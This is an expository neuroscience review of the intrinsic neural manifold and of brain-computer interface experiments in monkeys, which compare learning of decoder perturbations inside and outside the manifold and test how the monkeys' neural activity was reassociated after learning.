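# The intrinsic neural manifold as a constraint on learning: evidence from brain-computer interfaces

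## Population activity, manifolds and brain-computer interfaces

The intrinsic manifold of a group of neurons is the set of joint activity patterns that captures how those neurons normally vary together. It became a subject of experiment when Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, trained two rhesus monkeys to move a computer cursor with activity in the primary motor cortex, a brain region that helps control voluntary movement. Within a session, the monkeys readily learned new cursor controls that used their existing activity patterns but mostly failed to learn controls that required new ones. Neuroscientists still disagree about what the manifold is, partly because of how they measure it.

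### From spikes to points

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. For decades experimenters recorded one or a few neurons at a time and looked for the movement feature, such as direction or force, that each neuron's firing tracked. Kalaska (2019) reviews that work in *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* and concludes that it never produced a consensus on which features the neurons of any motor area encode. Implanted electrode arrays, which came into use around 2000, let researchers record many neurons at once and study their joint activity instead.

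Sadtler and colleagues used arrays of 96 electrodes. They counted a spike each time the voltage on an electrode crossed a threshold. The threshold was three times the typical size of the signal recorded while the monkey sat calmly in a darkened room. An electrode can pick up more than one nearby cell, so they treated all the crossings on one electrode as a single neural unit. They recorded 85 to 91 usable units each day.

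They then divided time into 45-millisecond bins and counted each unit's spikes in each bin. The roughly 90 counts from one bin define a point in the neural space, which has one axis for each unit. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three neurons. If one fires once in a bin, another twice and the third not at all, the population's state is the point (1, 2, 0). The counts change from bin to bin, so the point traces a path during a movement of the arm or cursor. Distances, angles and planes obey the same rules in 90 dimensions as in three.

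### Why the points leave most of the space empty

The points do not scatter in all directions, as they would if every unit fired independently, because the units belong to one circuit. The firing rates of two units that receive the same input tend to rise and fall together. If one unit excites an inhibitory cell that suppresses another unit, the second tends to be quiet when the first is active. The motor system is also highly redundant. In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021) point out that the primary motor cortex has tens of millions of neurons to control at most hundreds of muscles.

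In *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016) simulated two networks to see how wiring affects population activity, because the connections in a living brain are mostly unknown. Each network had 4,000 excitatory neurons as well as inhibitory ones. In one, the excitatory neurons formed 50 clusters of 80, with denser connections within clusters than between them. In the other, any two excitatory neurons were equally likely to be connected. With large samples, about 90% of the variance in spike counts was shared among neurons in the clustered network, and about 20 dimensions accounted for nearly all of the shared variance. In the unclustered network, only about 20% of the variance was shared, and it took 99 dimensions to account for nearly all of that.

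As the sample grew, these measures changed in recordings from the visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques much as they did in the clustered network, although Williamson and colleagues found no clear clusters in the recordings. So structured wiring can confine activity to a few dimensions, but the simulations do not establish that it does so in the motor cortex of a monkey doing a task.

### Factor analysis

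To find the occupied part of neural space, Sadtler and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the joint variation of many measured quantities by a few unmeasured ones, the factors. The model has two lines:

z ~ N(0, I)

u | z ~ N(Λz + μ, Ψ)

Here u is the list of spike counts in one bin (about 90 numbers) and z is the list of factors (ten numbers in the 2014 experiment). In the first line, the factors are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the second, the matrix Λ has a row for each unit and a column for each factor, and each entry is how strongly that factor raises or lowers that unit's activity. The vector μ contains the units' average activity. Ψ is a diagonal matrix with one variance per unit, so the variation it adds to one unit is unrelated to the variation it adds to any other.

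The model splits the covariance of the activity, which is the table of how every pair of units varies together, into two parts:

cov(u) = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Since Ψ is diagonal, all the variation that units share must come from Λ. Suppose there are three units and one factor, and Λ is the column (0.8, 0.6, −0.5). When the factor goes up, the first two units become more active and the third becomes less active. The covariance of the first two is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and that of the first and third is 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.40. If each unit has a total variance of 1, then 0.8² = 0.64 of the first unit's variance is shared and the remaining 0.36 is private.

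The intrinsic manifold is the column space of Λ, the set of all linear combinations of its columns. In the toy case this is a line through neural space, and in the 2014 experiment it was a flat ten-dimensional subspace of a roughly 90-dimensional space. The individual factors are less fundamental than the subspace, because rotating them changes neither ΛΛᵀ nor the fit to the data.

Private variation pushes activity off the manifold in nearly every bin, so a point off the manifold does not by itself count as a new pattern. The new patterns that matter for learning are new ways for units to vary together. The experimenters estimated the factors in each bin as their expected value given the spike counts. For activity centred on zero, this is ẑ = Λᵀ(ΛΛᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹u, which gives less weight to units with a lot of private noise.

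Principal component analysis (PCA) is the more familiar way to reduce many dimensions to a few. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. PCA uses total variance and doesn't separate the variance neurons share from the variance private to each one. Williamson and colleagues give the example of a population of fully independent neurons. Its dimension by total variance grows with every neuron added, but its shared dimension stays at zero. They prefer factor analysis for single-trial spike counts because a downstream area can average away private noise by pooling many neurons, but can average away shared variability less easily. Which variance counts as shared depends on which neurons are recorded. If a neuron covaries only with unrecorded cells, its shared variance will look private.

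### Flat subspaces and uncertain dimensions

In mathematics, a manifold can be curved. The surface of a bowl has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two coordinates locate any point on it, but an embedding dimension of three, because it curves through three-dimensional space. This example comes from The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, an essay on misuses of the term, which treats the flat planes in most diagrams as simplifications. Factor analysis and PCA can find only flat subspaces. Altan and colleagues simulated recordings of known dimension and found that linear methods overestimated the dimension when the data were curved, even without noise. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (2023) argues that activity in many brain regions should therefore appear high-dimensional when analyzed with linear methods, even where it encodes only a few variables.

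Even for a flat subspace, the experimenter has to choose the number of factors. Sadtler and colleagues fitted models with 2 to 30 factors to three quarters of each day's calibration data and tested how well each model predicted the remaining quarter. The best number ranged from 4 to 16 across days and averaged about ten. They had used ten factors every day, and on 78 of 88 days the ten-factor model was within one standard error of the best. They declined to claim a "true" dimension for the motor cortex.

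That caution is right, because the estimate depends on the task. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, note that studies of simple, instructed tasks tend to report about ten dimensions or fewer, while many studies with rich stimuli or looser tasks report far more. Their own estimator, which allows for curvature, supported a high dimension for visual cortex responses in mice that had viewed 2,800 images. When a monkey only moves a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, its motor cortex has little opportunity to produce varied activity. Sadtler and colleagues suspected that their own figure was too low for this reason.

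It also moves with the amount of recording. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, work this out for a common measure, the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ². It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and D when the variance spreads evenly over D directions. Under simplifying assumptions, the measured value relates to the true one by

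1/measured ≈ 1/samples + 1/units + 1/true

If a population's true dimension is 50, the formula gives a measured dimension of about 31 with 90 units and 1,400 samples, but about 22 with only 40 units from the same brain. The bias can also arise outside brains, and Chun and colleagues applied their corrected estimator to the internal activations of a large language model as well.

Dimensionality estimates from factor analysis, the method used in 2014, drift much as the participation ratio does. In the visual cortex recordings of Williamson and colleagues, the number of shared dimensions kept rising as they added neurons or recording time. But the five strongest dimensions kept nearly the same directions as the sample grew from 20 neurons to 80, and the newly found dimensions explained little. It therefore seems best to treat an estimated manifold as a few well-measured directions plus others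 that are less certain, and to give those top few directions much more weight than the total of ten.

### What a brain-computer interface adds

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into the movement of a device. In *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023) describe how sensors measure this activity, an algorithm called the decoder translates it into a movement command, and the user perceives the result and adjusts. Because the user adjusts, the control is closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the decoder only predicts movements from stored recordings, and Dadarlat and colleagues warn that better predictions in such a test do not necessarily give the user better control.

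For people with paralysis the device is the purpose. For the study of learning, the attraction is that the experimenter writes the decoder. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, express a typical one as

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ + b

where xₜ is the cursor's position and velocity at time t and uₜ is the recorded activity. The matrix A carries over part of the cursor's previous state, which smooths the motion, and b is a constant offset. Each column of B belongs to one unit and fixes the direction and distance by which a spike from that unit pushes the cursor.

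The link between neural activity and movement is clearer for a BCI cursor than for an arm. Experimenters record only a small fraction of the neurons that drive an arm, the arm's mechanics are nonlinear, and the animal both feels and sees it. With a BCI cursor, the recorded units are the only ones that drive the movement directly, the mapping from their activity to the movement can be linear, and the relevant feedback is only visual. Controlling the cursor still takes skill. The two monkeys studied by Golub and colleagues saw the cursor with a delay of 100 to 133 milliseconds, yet aimed from its actual position at that moment, which suggests that they predicted it.

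Because the experimenter knows the decoder, they can compute every pattern of activity that would succeed before the monkey has tried anything. Suppose the cursor must move right at a certain speed. With 90 units and two components of velocity, this gives two equations in 90 unknowns, and the solutions form an 88-dimensional flat region of neural space. The experimenter can move this region by changing the decoder. The equations don't describe how the brain produces the activity. Unrecorded neurons still influence the recorded ones, and Dadarlat and colleagues cite work in which blocking plasticity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, abolished the ability to learn a decoder that used only motor cortex.

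### Capacity or habit

*A neural manifold view of the brain* (Perich and Narain, 2025) defines a neural manifold as the possible collective states of a population, given constraints that include both the circuit's connections and the animal's behaviour. This is a strong definition because it covers possible states, while electrodes record only those that occur. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (Feulner and Clopath, 2021) gives two possible explanations for low-dimensional activity. The connections may produce it, or experimenters may have set tasks too simple for much else to appear. The question is still debated. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2026), *Juan Gallego discusses how manifolds are transforming our understanding*, the neuroscientist Juan Gallego maintained that a wealth of evidence shows that manifolds are real and useful.

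The manifold may reflect what the circuit can do, or only what it happened to do during the recording. Passive recording cannot separate these explanations, because an animal that never produces a pattern may be unable to produce it or may have had no reason to. A BCI can supply a reason by rewarding the animal for producing that pattern.

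## The 2014 experiment: decoders inside and outside the manifold

If the manifold only reflects what a monkey has done so far, rewarding different activity should lead the monkey to produce patterns outside it. Sadtler and colleagues tested this by changing the decoder partway through a session. Some of the new decoders worked with the monkey's familiar patterns, while others required new ones. They ran 109 sessions on 88 days with two monkeys, J and L.

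### A session from calibration to washout

The experimenters began each day with 80 calibration trials, which they used to estimate that day's manifold and fit the intuitive decoder. These trials provided about 1,400 time bins, or roughly one minute of neural activity.

To fit a decoder, the experimenters had to pair neural activity with the movement the monkey intended, which they assumed was straight towards the target. On some days monkey J used the previous day's decoder while they recorded this activity. On others it watched the cursor move to the targets automatically. The team introduced this second method because they worried that reusing a decoder might carry effects from one day to the next. Neither method suited monkey L, whose signals changed more between days, so it watched 16 trials and then took control in stages. At first the software removed all sideways motion of the cursor,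 then restored it step by step as the experimenters refitted the decoder.

The monkeys then completed a baseline block with the intuitive decoder, which lasted 400 trials for monkey J and 250 for monkey L. In each trial, the cursor appeared at the centre of the workspace and one of eight evenly spaced targets appeared 150 mm away (125 mm for monkey L). The cursor stayed still for 300 milliseconds, and the monkey then had 7.5 seconds to move it to the target for a juice reward. A failure led to a 1.5-second time-out. With the intuitive decoder, both monkeys succeeded on nearly every trial and took 0.8 to 1 second on average.

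Then, without a pause or cue, the experimenters switched to a perturbed decoder for 600 trials (monkey J) or 400 trials (monkey L). The session ended with a washout block of 200 trials with the intuitive decoder. For monkey L, a computer randomized the order of within-manifold and outside-manifold perturbations. For monkey J, the experimenters often alternated the two types from day to day.

### Two places to change the decoder

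The decoder updated the cursor's velocity every 45 milliseconds:

xₜ = M₁xₜ₋₁ + M₂uₜ

As in a typical BCI decoder, the first term carries over past motion and the second adds the effect of the current activity. Here xₜ holds only the horizontal and vertical velocity, and uₜ holds the spike counts, each standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M₁ was close to the identity matrix, so the cursor kept most of its velocity from one bin to the next, and the activity in each bin changed its velocity only slightly.

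Many BCI decoders go from spike counts to velocity in one step. Sadtler and colleagues routed the signal through the manifold instead, by building M₂ from three matrices:

M₂ = KΣβ

The matrix on the right acts first. β has ten rows and about 90 columns, and it estimates the ten factors from the spike counts using the factor analysis expression Λᵀ(ΛΛᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹. Σ is diagonal and divides each factor by its standard deviation, which puts all ten on the same scale. K has two rows and ten columns and turns the scaled factors into a push on the cursor. K comes from the Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the next state from the last one and then corrects the prediction with noisy new measurements, giving more weight to reliable ones. The monkeys controlled the cursor about as well with this two-step decoder as with an ordinary Kalman filter.

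The detour gave the experimenters two places to intervene. In a within-manifold perturbation they shuffled the ten factors on their way to K:

M₂ = KηΣβ

The matrix η has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros everywhere else, so it only reorders the factors it multiplies. If it swaps factors 3 and 7, activity along factor 3 moves the cursor the way activity along factor 7 used to. The decoder still estimates the factors correctly, so a monkey can regain control by linking its old activity patterns to different movements.

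In an outside-manifold perturbation the experimenters shuffled the units before the decoder estimated any factors:

M₂ = KΣβη

This η is much larger, with a row and a column for every unit. It might put the counts from electrode 12 where those from electrode 57 belong. The entries of β depend on how the units normally vary together, so after the shuffle they no longer match the units whose counts they multiply. The ten numbers that reach K therefore no longer reflect the monkey's natural patterns. To restore the old control, unit 12 would have to take part in the patterns that unit 57 used to take part in.

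Both perturbations rearrange elements of the original decoder without adding new ones. Because the experimenters had standardised the counts and the factors, neither perturbation required a unit to fire outside the range they had observed. This matters for interpreting a failure to learn, since a monkey could hardly learn a decoder that required impossible firing rates.

Many sets of factors span the same manifold, so the experimenters had some choice in which set to shuffle. As Sadtler notes in the dissertation *Investigating the Neural Basis of Learning Using Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2014), they used the raw factors, which all varied by similar amounts during the task. If they had first ordered the factors by the variance each explained, a shuffle could have made control depend largely on a direction in which the activity hardly varied.

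### A three-unit example

Suppose an experimenter records three units. Units 1 and 3 always rise and fall together by the same amount, and unit 2 varies separately. If we measure activity relative to each unit's average and ignore private noise, every pattern has the form (a, b, a). These patterns fill a plane, the manifold, in the three-dimensional neural space. Suppose also that the cursor moves along a line. The decoder computes its velocity by multiplying each unit's activity by that unit's entry in a readout and adding the results.

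| Readout | Velocity from a familiar pattern (a, b, a) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | √2 × a | In the manifold (intuitive decoder) |
| (0, 1, 0) | b | In the manifold |
| (1, 0, −1)/√2 | 0 | At right angles to the manifold |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (a + b)/√2 | Tilted 30° out of the manifold |

With the readout (0, 1, 0), the monkey can move the cursor by raising the activity of unit 2. It already produces that pattern and only has to discover that the pattern now moves the cursor. With (1, 0, −1)/√2, the contributions of units 1 and 3 cancel in every familiar pattern, so the cursor stays still. To move it, the monkey must raise the activity of unit 1 while lowering that of unit 3, which it has never done.

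The readout (1, 1, 0)/√2 comes from swapping the entries for units 2 and 3 in the intuitive decoder, the same operation as in the real outside-manifold perturbations. It lies partly inside the manifold, so familiar patterns still move the cursor. The pattern closest to average activity that gives a velocity of 1 is (0.71, 0.71, 0), which is new because units 1 and 3 differ. But the familiar pattern (0.47, 0.94, 0.47) gives the same velocity and is only about 15% further from average activity, so a monkey could use this decoder tolerably well without leaving the manifold.

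The outside-manifold perturbations of 2014 were mixed in the same way. Familiar activity had ten dimensions and the cursor's velocity only two, so a shuffle of the units would almost never stop every familiar pattern from moving the cursor. It would weaken or misdirect their effects, and full control with familiar patterns might then require more extreme activity than the monkey normally produced. A perturbation could be more or less outside the manifold, depending on which shuffle the experimenters chose.

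### Choosing one decoder from millions

The experimenters considered all 3,628,800 possible orderings of the ten factors for each within-manifold session. They could not do the same for the units, because ninety units can be ordered in more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways. For monkey J, they shuffled only the units whose activity varied most during the task, 39 on average, because shuffling the others would have disturbed the cursor less. They drew 6 million of these shuffles at random.

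They changed the procedure for monkey L. They sorted the units into ten groups of equal size and an eleventh for the leftover units, whose activity varied least. They then shuffled the ten equal groups as blocks, which gave 3,628,800 candidate perturbations, the same number as for the within-manifold perturbations.

Next they predicted how each candidate would move the cursor if the monkey's neural activity stayed the same. They took the average activity for each of the eight targets from the first 200 baseline trials (150 for monkey L), multiplied it by the candidate's M₂, and compared the resulting velocities with those from the intuitive decoder. They kept a candidate only if, for every target, the change in direction and the new speed both fell within set ranges. The ranges varied by session, but on average they were about 20° to 44° for the change in direction and 0.7 to 5.5 mm per second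 for the speed. They then picked one of the remaining candidates arbitrarily. Each speed is the contribution from a single time bin, and these contributions accumulated, so the cursor could still cross 150 mm in about a second.

The experimenters wanted a decoder hard enough to require learning but not so hard that the monkey couldn't control the cursor at all. Gurnani, Liu and Brunton (2026), in *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, add that existing activity had to move the cursor visibly, even if in the wrong direction, to keep the animals motivated. So the experiment did not include the extreme case in the table, a decoder with which familiar activity doesn't move the cursor. It compared within-manifold perturbations with outside-manifold ones that were moderately difficult at the start.

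### What the monkeys learned

Sadtler and colleagues wanted a single score that combined the success rate with the time taken to reach the target. They standardised both measures, so that performance over any 50 trials became a point in a plane. Let P₀ be the average performance in the baseline block, P₁ the performance in the first 50 trials with the new decoder, and Pⱼ the performance in a later set of 50. Then

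amount of learning = (Pⱼ − P₁)·(P₀ − P₁) / |P₀ − P₁|²

A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means a full return to baseline. Suppose a monkey loses 3 standardised units of success and 4 of speed after the switch. If it later regains 1.5 units of success and 2 of speed, its score is (1.5 × 3 + 2 × 4)/25 = 0.5. If it regains all the success and none of the speed, its score is 9/25 = 0.36.

For each session, the researchers kept the score from the best block of 50 trials. Picking the best of eight or twelve noisy scores makes the result somewhat too high, but it does this for both types of perturbation.

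Both monkeys learned the within-manifold perturbations better than the outside-manifold ones. Each P-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two types did not differ.

| | Monkey J | Monkey L |
|---|---|---|
| Within-manifold sessions | 28 | 14 |
| Outside-manifold sessions | 39 | 15 |
| Difference in amount of learning | P < 10⁻⁶ | P < 10⁻³ |
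| Difference in success-rate gain | P < 10⁻³ | P = 0.088 |
| Difference in acquisition-time gain | P < 10⁻⁴ | P = 0.0014 |
| Difference in after-effect | P < 10⁻³ | P > 0.05 |

For monkey L, the difference in success rate was not significant at the 0.05 level, so the evidence from that animal rests more on how quickly it reached the targets.

The session counts leave out days when the monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new decoder. This excluded 9 of monkey J's 48 outside-manifold sessions and 2 of its 30 within-manifold sessions. If the monkey stopped because it was failing, excluding those sessions made outside-manifold learning look better than it was. For monkey L, the methods section implies 14 outside-manifold sessions, but the results give 15. One session is unlikely to matter to a difference of this size.

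The after-effects in the last row come from the washout block, when the original decoder returns. A monkey that has adapted to the new decoder should perform worse at first when this happens, whereas one that merely tried harder towards the end of the perturbation block should not. Monkey J showed larger after-effects following within-manifold perturbations than outside-manifold ones. Monkey L showed the same tendency, but it was not significant.

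Neither monkey became better at learning new decoders over the weeks and months of the study. The gap in learning between decoders inside and outside the manifold was present in the earliest sessions and did not close. Because the experimenters chose a new perturbation for each session, these results test whether the monkeys became better at adapting in general and do not show what practice with one decoder would achieve.

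Sadtler also looked at the eight targets separately. Under any decoder, each target has a point in neural space that sends the cursor straight to it at a given speed, and a perturbation moves this point. The angle between the old and new points predicted how badly the monkey did on that target in its first five trials, for both types of perturbation. By the last five trials of a within-manifold block, performance had recovered most on the targets with the largest angles, but in the outside-manifold blocks it had improved very little.

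### Rival explanations

The outside-manifold perturbations could have been harder for a reason unrelated to the manifold. A fair comparison requires decoders that are matched in other respects, as two are in the three-unit example. The readouts (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1)/√2 are both at 90° to the intuitive decoder. Suppose the monkey used to produce the pattern (1, 0, 1), which moved the cursor at a velocity of 1.41. With either new readout, the same pattern gives a velocity of 0. The smallest change that restores the old velocity leads to (1, 1.41, 1) with the first readout and to (2, 0, 0) with the second, and both changes have a length of 1.41. The two decoders therefore match in their angle to the old one, their initial performance and the amount of change they require, but only the second requires units 1 and 3 to fire at different rates.

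Sadtler and colleagues checked that their real decoders matched in these respects by comparing the initial drop in performance, the angle between the old and new decoders, and the change in tuning each unit would need. They found no significant difference between the two types of decoder on any measure in either monkey (P-values from 0.11 to 0.93).

The initial drop is the distance |P₀ − P₁| used in the learning score. This distance should have been larger for outside-manifold perturbations if they had simply been harder to use at first.

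A monkey might search through neural space for a usable decoder and take longer to find a distant one. To address this possibility, the experimenters measured the angles between the intuitive and perturbed planes, each defined by the two rows of that decoder's M₂. In most sessions, the average angle was between 40° and 80°. The perturbations were therefore not rotations of the cursor's movements on the screen, a common test in studies of motor learning. A rotation mixes the two rows of M₂ but leaves their plane unchanged, so the angle would have been zero.

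Tuning needs a longer calculation. Motor cortex neurons typically have a preferred direction, the direction of movement for which they are most active, and earlier studies had found that these directions shift during learning. For each target, the experimenters took the average baseline activity u and computed the nearest pattern u′ that would produce the old velocity through the new decoder M₂′:

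u′ = u + M₂′ᵀ(M₂′M₂′ᵀ)⁻¹(M₂ − M₂′)u

This is the same calculation that gave (1, 1.41, 1) and (2, 0, 0) above. The researchers then calculated how far each unit's preferred direction would have to turn to produce the new patterns. The formula does not account for the manifold, so it measures only how much each unit would have to change individually. By that measure, the two types of perturbation required about the same amount of change.

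Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, especially with monkey L's 14 and 15 sessions. A better test is whether these properties predicted learning among perturbations of the same type. A larger initial drop went with more learning in monkey J and, for outside-manifold perturbations only, with less learning in monkey L. (Sadtler and colleagues speculate that difficulty motivated one monkey and frustrated the other.) Larger angles went with less learning in monkey L but not in monkey J, and the required tuning change predicted learning in neither. None of the three properties was consistently related to learning across the two animals, so none is likely to explain a difference that both showed.

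A difference in the size of the search is harder to rule out. Within-manifold perturbations changed the decoder in only ten dimensions of neural space. For monkey J, outside-manifold perturbations changed it in as many dimensions as there were shuffled units, 39 on average, so the monkey may have had more dimensions to search. The experimenters grouped monkey L's units to try to remove this difference, and monkey L still learned the within-manifold perturbations better. But the grouping equalised the number of decoders that the experimenters could choose from. A monkey that did not know about the groups could still have had to search more than ten dimensions of activity, so this control is useful but weaker than the others.

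The monkeys' hands barely moved under any of the decoders, and they moved much more slowly than in an ordinary reaching task. This makes it less likely that arm movements, rather than the decoder, shaped the neural activity. The monkeys' arms were loosely restrained, and a marker tracked the hand opposite the recorded side of the brain.

Sadtler and colleagues concluded that the most parsimonious explanation for how well a new decoder could be learned was whether it lay within the manifold. That seems right for the average difference between the two types of decoder. The experimenters had matched the two types where they could, and an account based on single units gave no reason to expect a difference.

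### Limits of time, cause and category

The monkeys had 400 to 600 trials with each new decoder. Sadtler and colleagues left open whether more time would have allowed them to learn the outside-manifold perturbations, and Kalaska points to other experiments in which monkeys adapted to arbitrary decoders after several sessions of practice. Sadtler and colleagues suggested that learning the two types of perturbation depends on different processes. Within-manifold learning would use the fast mechanisms by which people and animals adapt a familiar movement, while outside-manifold learning would need the slower ones used to learn a new skill and might require the manifold to expand or turn.

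The learning score also measures how well the monkey controls the cursor, not its neural activity, so it cannot show why a monkey fails with an outside-manifold perturbation. The monkey may be unable to produce the patterns that would work, or it may be able to produce them but never try them, and so never be rewarded for them. Distinguishing these explanations requires analyzing the neural activity or using a task that leads the monkey towards the new patterns.

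The best-known claim in Sadtler and colleagues' 2014 paper is that low-dimensional projections of neural data "can reveal causal constraints on the activity attainable by networks of neurons". Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) share this interpretation. They write in *The geometry of cognition* that the result gave the low-dimensional description "causal force", though they add that the manifold in question was a linear subspace estimated by factor analysis.

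The experimenters changed the decoder, and so which activity earned juice, and measured how well the monkeys adjusted. The results are good evidence that something limits what a monkey can learn within a few hours, and that the manifold predicts roughly where the limit falls. The experimenters did not alter the manifold or the connections that might produce it, and they wrote only that the manifold "presumably" reflects the underlying circuit. The limit could also lie in the inputs to the motor cortex or in the way the animal searches for a solution.

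Learning varied widely within each type of perturbation. The monkeys readily learned a few outside-manifold perturbations and made little progress with some within-manifold ones. Errors in the estimated number of dimensions may partly explain this. Sadtler and colleagues suspected that ten dimensions was too few, in which case some decoders they classed as outside the manifold were really inside it. The reverse would be true on any days when ten was too many. They point out that either error would mix the two groups and make the measured difference in learning too small.

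Part of the spread in learning may arise because the two categories ignore how far each decoder tilted out of the manifold. Sadtler and colleagues did not include this tilt among the properties they compared with learning within each type of perturbation. But tilt could not explain why the monkeys learned some within-manifold perturbations much better than others, because those decoders all used the same ten factors. Gurnani and colleagues argue that the shape of the manifold alone cannot account for this variation. Based on simulated networks, they propose that it also depends on how easily inputs can push the activity in the directions a decoder needs.

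## What changed in the brain when monkeys learned within the manifold

In *Learning by neural reassociation*, Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018) examined how the monkeys' neural activity changed once they had learned a new decoder, which the 2014 learning score could not show. They reanalysed the within-manifold sessions of monkeys J and L and added sessions from a third monkey, N. All three monkeys kept producing much the same activity patterns as before, but used them for different movements.

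The analysis covered the 48 of 53 sessions in which both the success rate and the time to reach the target improved significantly. In one of monkey J's sessions, the switch to the new decoder cut the success rate from 100% to 18% and raised the average time from 0.88 to 3.73 seconds. In its best 50 trials with the new decoder, the monkey again succeeded every time but took an average of 1.88 seconds. The monkeys generally didn't regain their old speed, so an account of their learning has to explain both why they improved and why they remained slower than before.

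Golub and colleagues compared neural activity in the last 50 successful trials with the intuitive decoder to activity in the successful trials from the best block of 50 with the new decoder. They described the activity in each time bin by its ten factors and sorted these patterns into eight groups by the direction from the cursor to the target at that moment. Together, the eight groups make up the neural repertoire. An analysis of ten factors could miss new patterns outside the manifold, so they also checked whether the manifold still described the activity after learning. In 33 of the 48 sessions, the share of variance it explained was at least 90% of what it had been before.

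### Three ways to regain control

The researchers first considered three strategies a monkey might use. In realignment, it produces whatever patterns inside the manifold move the cursor best, whether or not it has produced them before. In rescaling, it varies its activity more along factors whose effect on the cursor the new decoder has weakened, and less along factors whose effect has grown. In reassociation, it keeps its old repertoire of patterns but links them to different intended movements.

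An example with two factors shows the difference. Suppose the intuitive decoder sets the cursor's horizontal velocity to factor 1 and its vertical velocity to three times factor 2. The monkey moves the cursor right with the pattern (3, 0) and up with (0, 1), both at a speed of 3, and uses patterns in between for the diagonals. If we ignore noise, its repertoire is an ellipse three times as wide as it is tall. A new decoder then sets the horizontal velocity to factor 2 and the vertical velocity to factor 1. Suppose the units' firing limits allow any pattern within a distance of 4 from average activity.

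| Strategy | Pattern for moving right | Resulting movement | In the old repertoire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | (3, 0) | Up, at speed 3 | Yes |
| Reassociation | (0, 1) | Right, at speed 1 | Yes |
| Rescaling | (0, 3) | Right, at speed 3 | No |
| Realignment | (0, 4) | Right, at speed 4 | No |

All four patterns lie in the manifold, which here is the whole plane, and none requires a unit to exceed its limits. But the monkey has never produced (0, 3) or (0, 4). Reassociation lets it steer correctly but is suboptimal, because the monkey moves right at only a third of its old speed when no familiar pattern has a larger value of factor 2.

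All three strategies change the patterns the monkey uses for a particular movement. Only realignment and rescaling change the repertoire as a whole.

### From strategies to numbers

To test the strategies, Golub and colleagues calculated the activity each one would produce in every session. They measured how well a pattern z moves the cursor in direction θ by its progress:

P(z, θ) = (cos θ, sin θ)·(Bz + c)

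Here B is the part of the new decoder that turns factors into velocity, and c is a constant offset. For realignment, they looked for the average pattern μ that makes the most progress:

maximise P(μ, θ), subject to μ = βγ and γ_min ≤ γ ≤ γ_max

The list γ contains each unit's average spike count, and β converts these counts into factors. The limits are each unit's lowest and highest average counts across the eight directions before learning. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

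Reassociation adds the constraint that μ must be a weighted average of familiar patterns, meaning the average patterns the monkey already used for each direction. The researchers calculated these for 120 directions spaced 3° apart. Because progress is a linear function of the pattern, mixing two patterns never produces more progress than the better one alone, so the solution is always a single familiar pattern. In the two-factor example, it is (0, 1), the old pattern for moving up.

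For rescaling, they multiplied each factor's activity by the ratio of its old push on the cursor to its new one. In the example, factor 2's push falls from 3 to 1, so its activity triples. They then searched the rescaled repertoire in the same way.

Real activity varies from bin to bin, so the researchers scattered patterns around each predicted average, using the variability they had measured before learning. They threw out any pattern in which a unit fired outside its observed range. All three predictions were made without activity recorded after learning, so the researchers could not have adjusted a strategy to fit the result.

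### Old patterns for new movements

If the repertoire stays the same, patterns from after learning should lie as close to the earlier patterns as those lie to one another. The researchers measured this with

d = λρ/ν − 1

where ρ is the distance from a later pattern to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the earlier ones, ν is the average of the same distance within the earlier patterns, and λ corrects for a small difference in sample size. A value near 0 means that the repertoire has not changed. A positive value means that it has expanded or moved, and a negative value that it has shrunk.

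The measured values were close to 0 in all three monkeys. Across 384 combinations of session and direction, they did not differ significantly from the predictions of reassociation (P = 0.55), but they did differ from those of realignment and rescaling (P < 10⁻¹⁰). A repertoire that shrank and moved at the same time could also score near 0, so Golub and colleagues added other tests.

One analysis measured variance along the directions in neural space that each decoder reads. Realignment should increase variance along the new decoder's directions, because the monkey would add strong patterns there. Rescaling should increase it along the old decoder's directions, which usually have less effect on the cursor after the switch. Variance did not change significantly along either set of directions (P = 0.069 for the new decoder and 0.19 for the old). Reassociation's prediction for the new decoder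 also differed significantly from the data (P = 0.006), but by far less than the predictions of the other two strategies.

Each strategy also predicts how quickly the monkeys should move the cursor to the target. Realignment predicted much faster movements than the monkeys achieved, and rescaling predicted slightly faster ones (P = 0.011). The times predicted by reassociation did not differ significantly from the real ones (P = 0.46). The researchers scaled these predictions using the monkeys' actual times, but they applied the same scale to every strategy, so the scaling cannot explain why one fitted better than another. As in the two-factor example, the monkeys improved mainly by steering more accurately, and the cursor's moment-to-moment speed hardly rose.

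A weaker form of realignment was harder to exclude. To match the monkeys' performance, the activity for each movement would have needed to shift only about 15% of the way to the optimal patterns, which would barely change the repertoire as a whole. But such a small shift would also leave the patterns for each movement close to where they started, and the recorded patterns had moved much further (P < 10⁻¹⁰). The recordings also ruled out a more restrictive strategy, in which a monkey merely stops using the patterns that no longer work for a movement, because the monkeys had started using patterns that previously served other movements.

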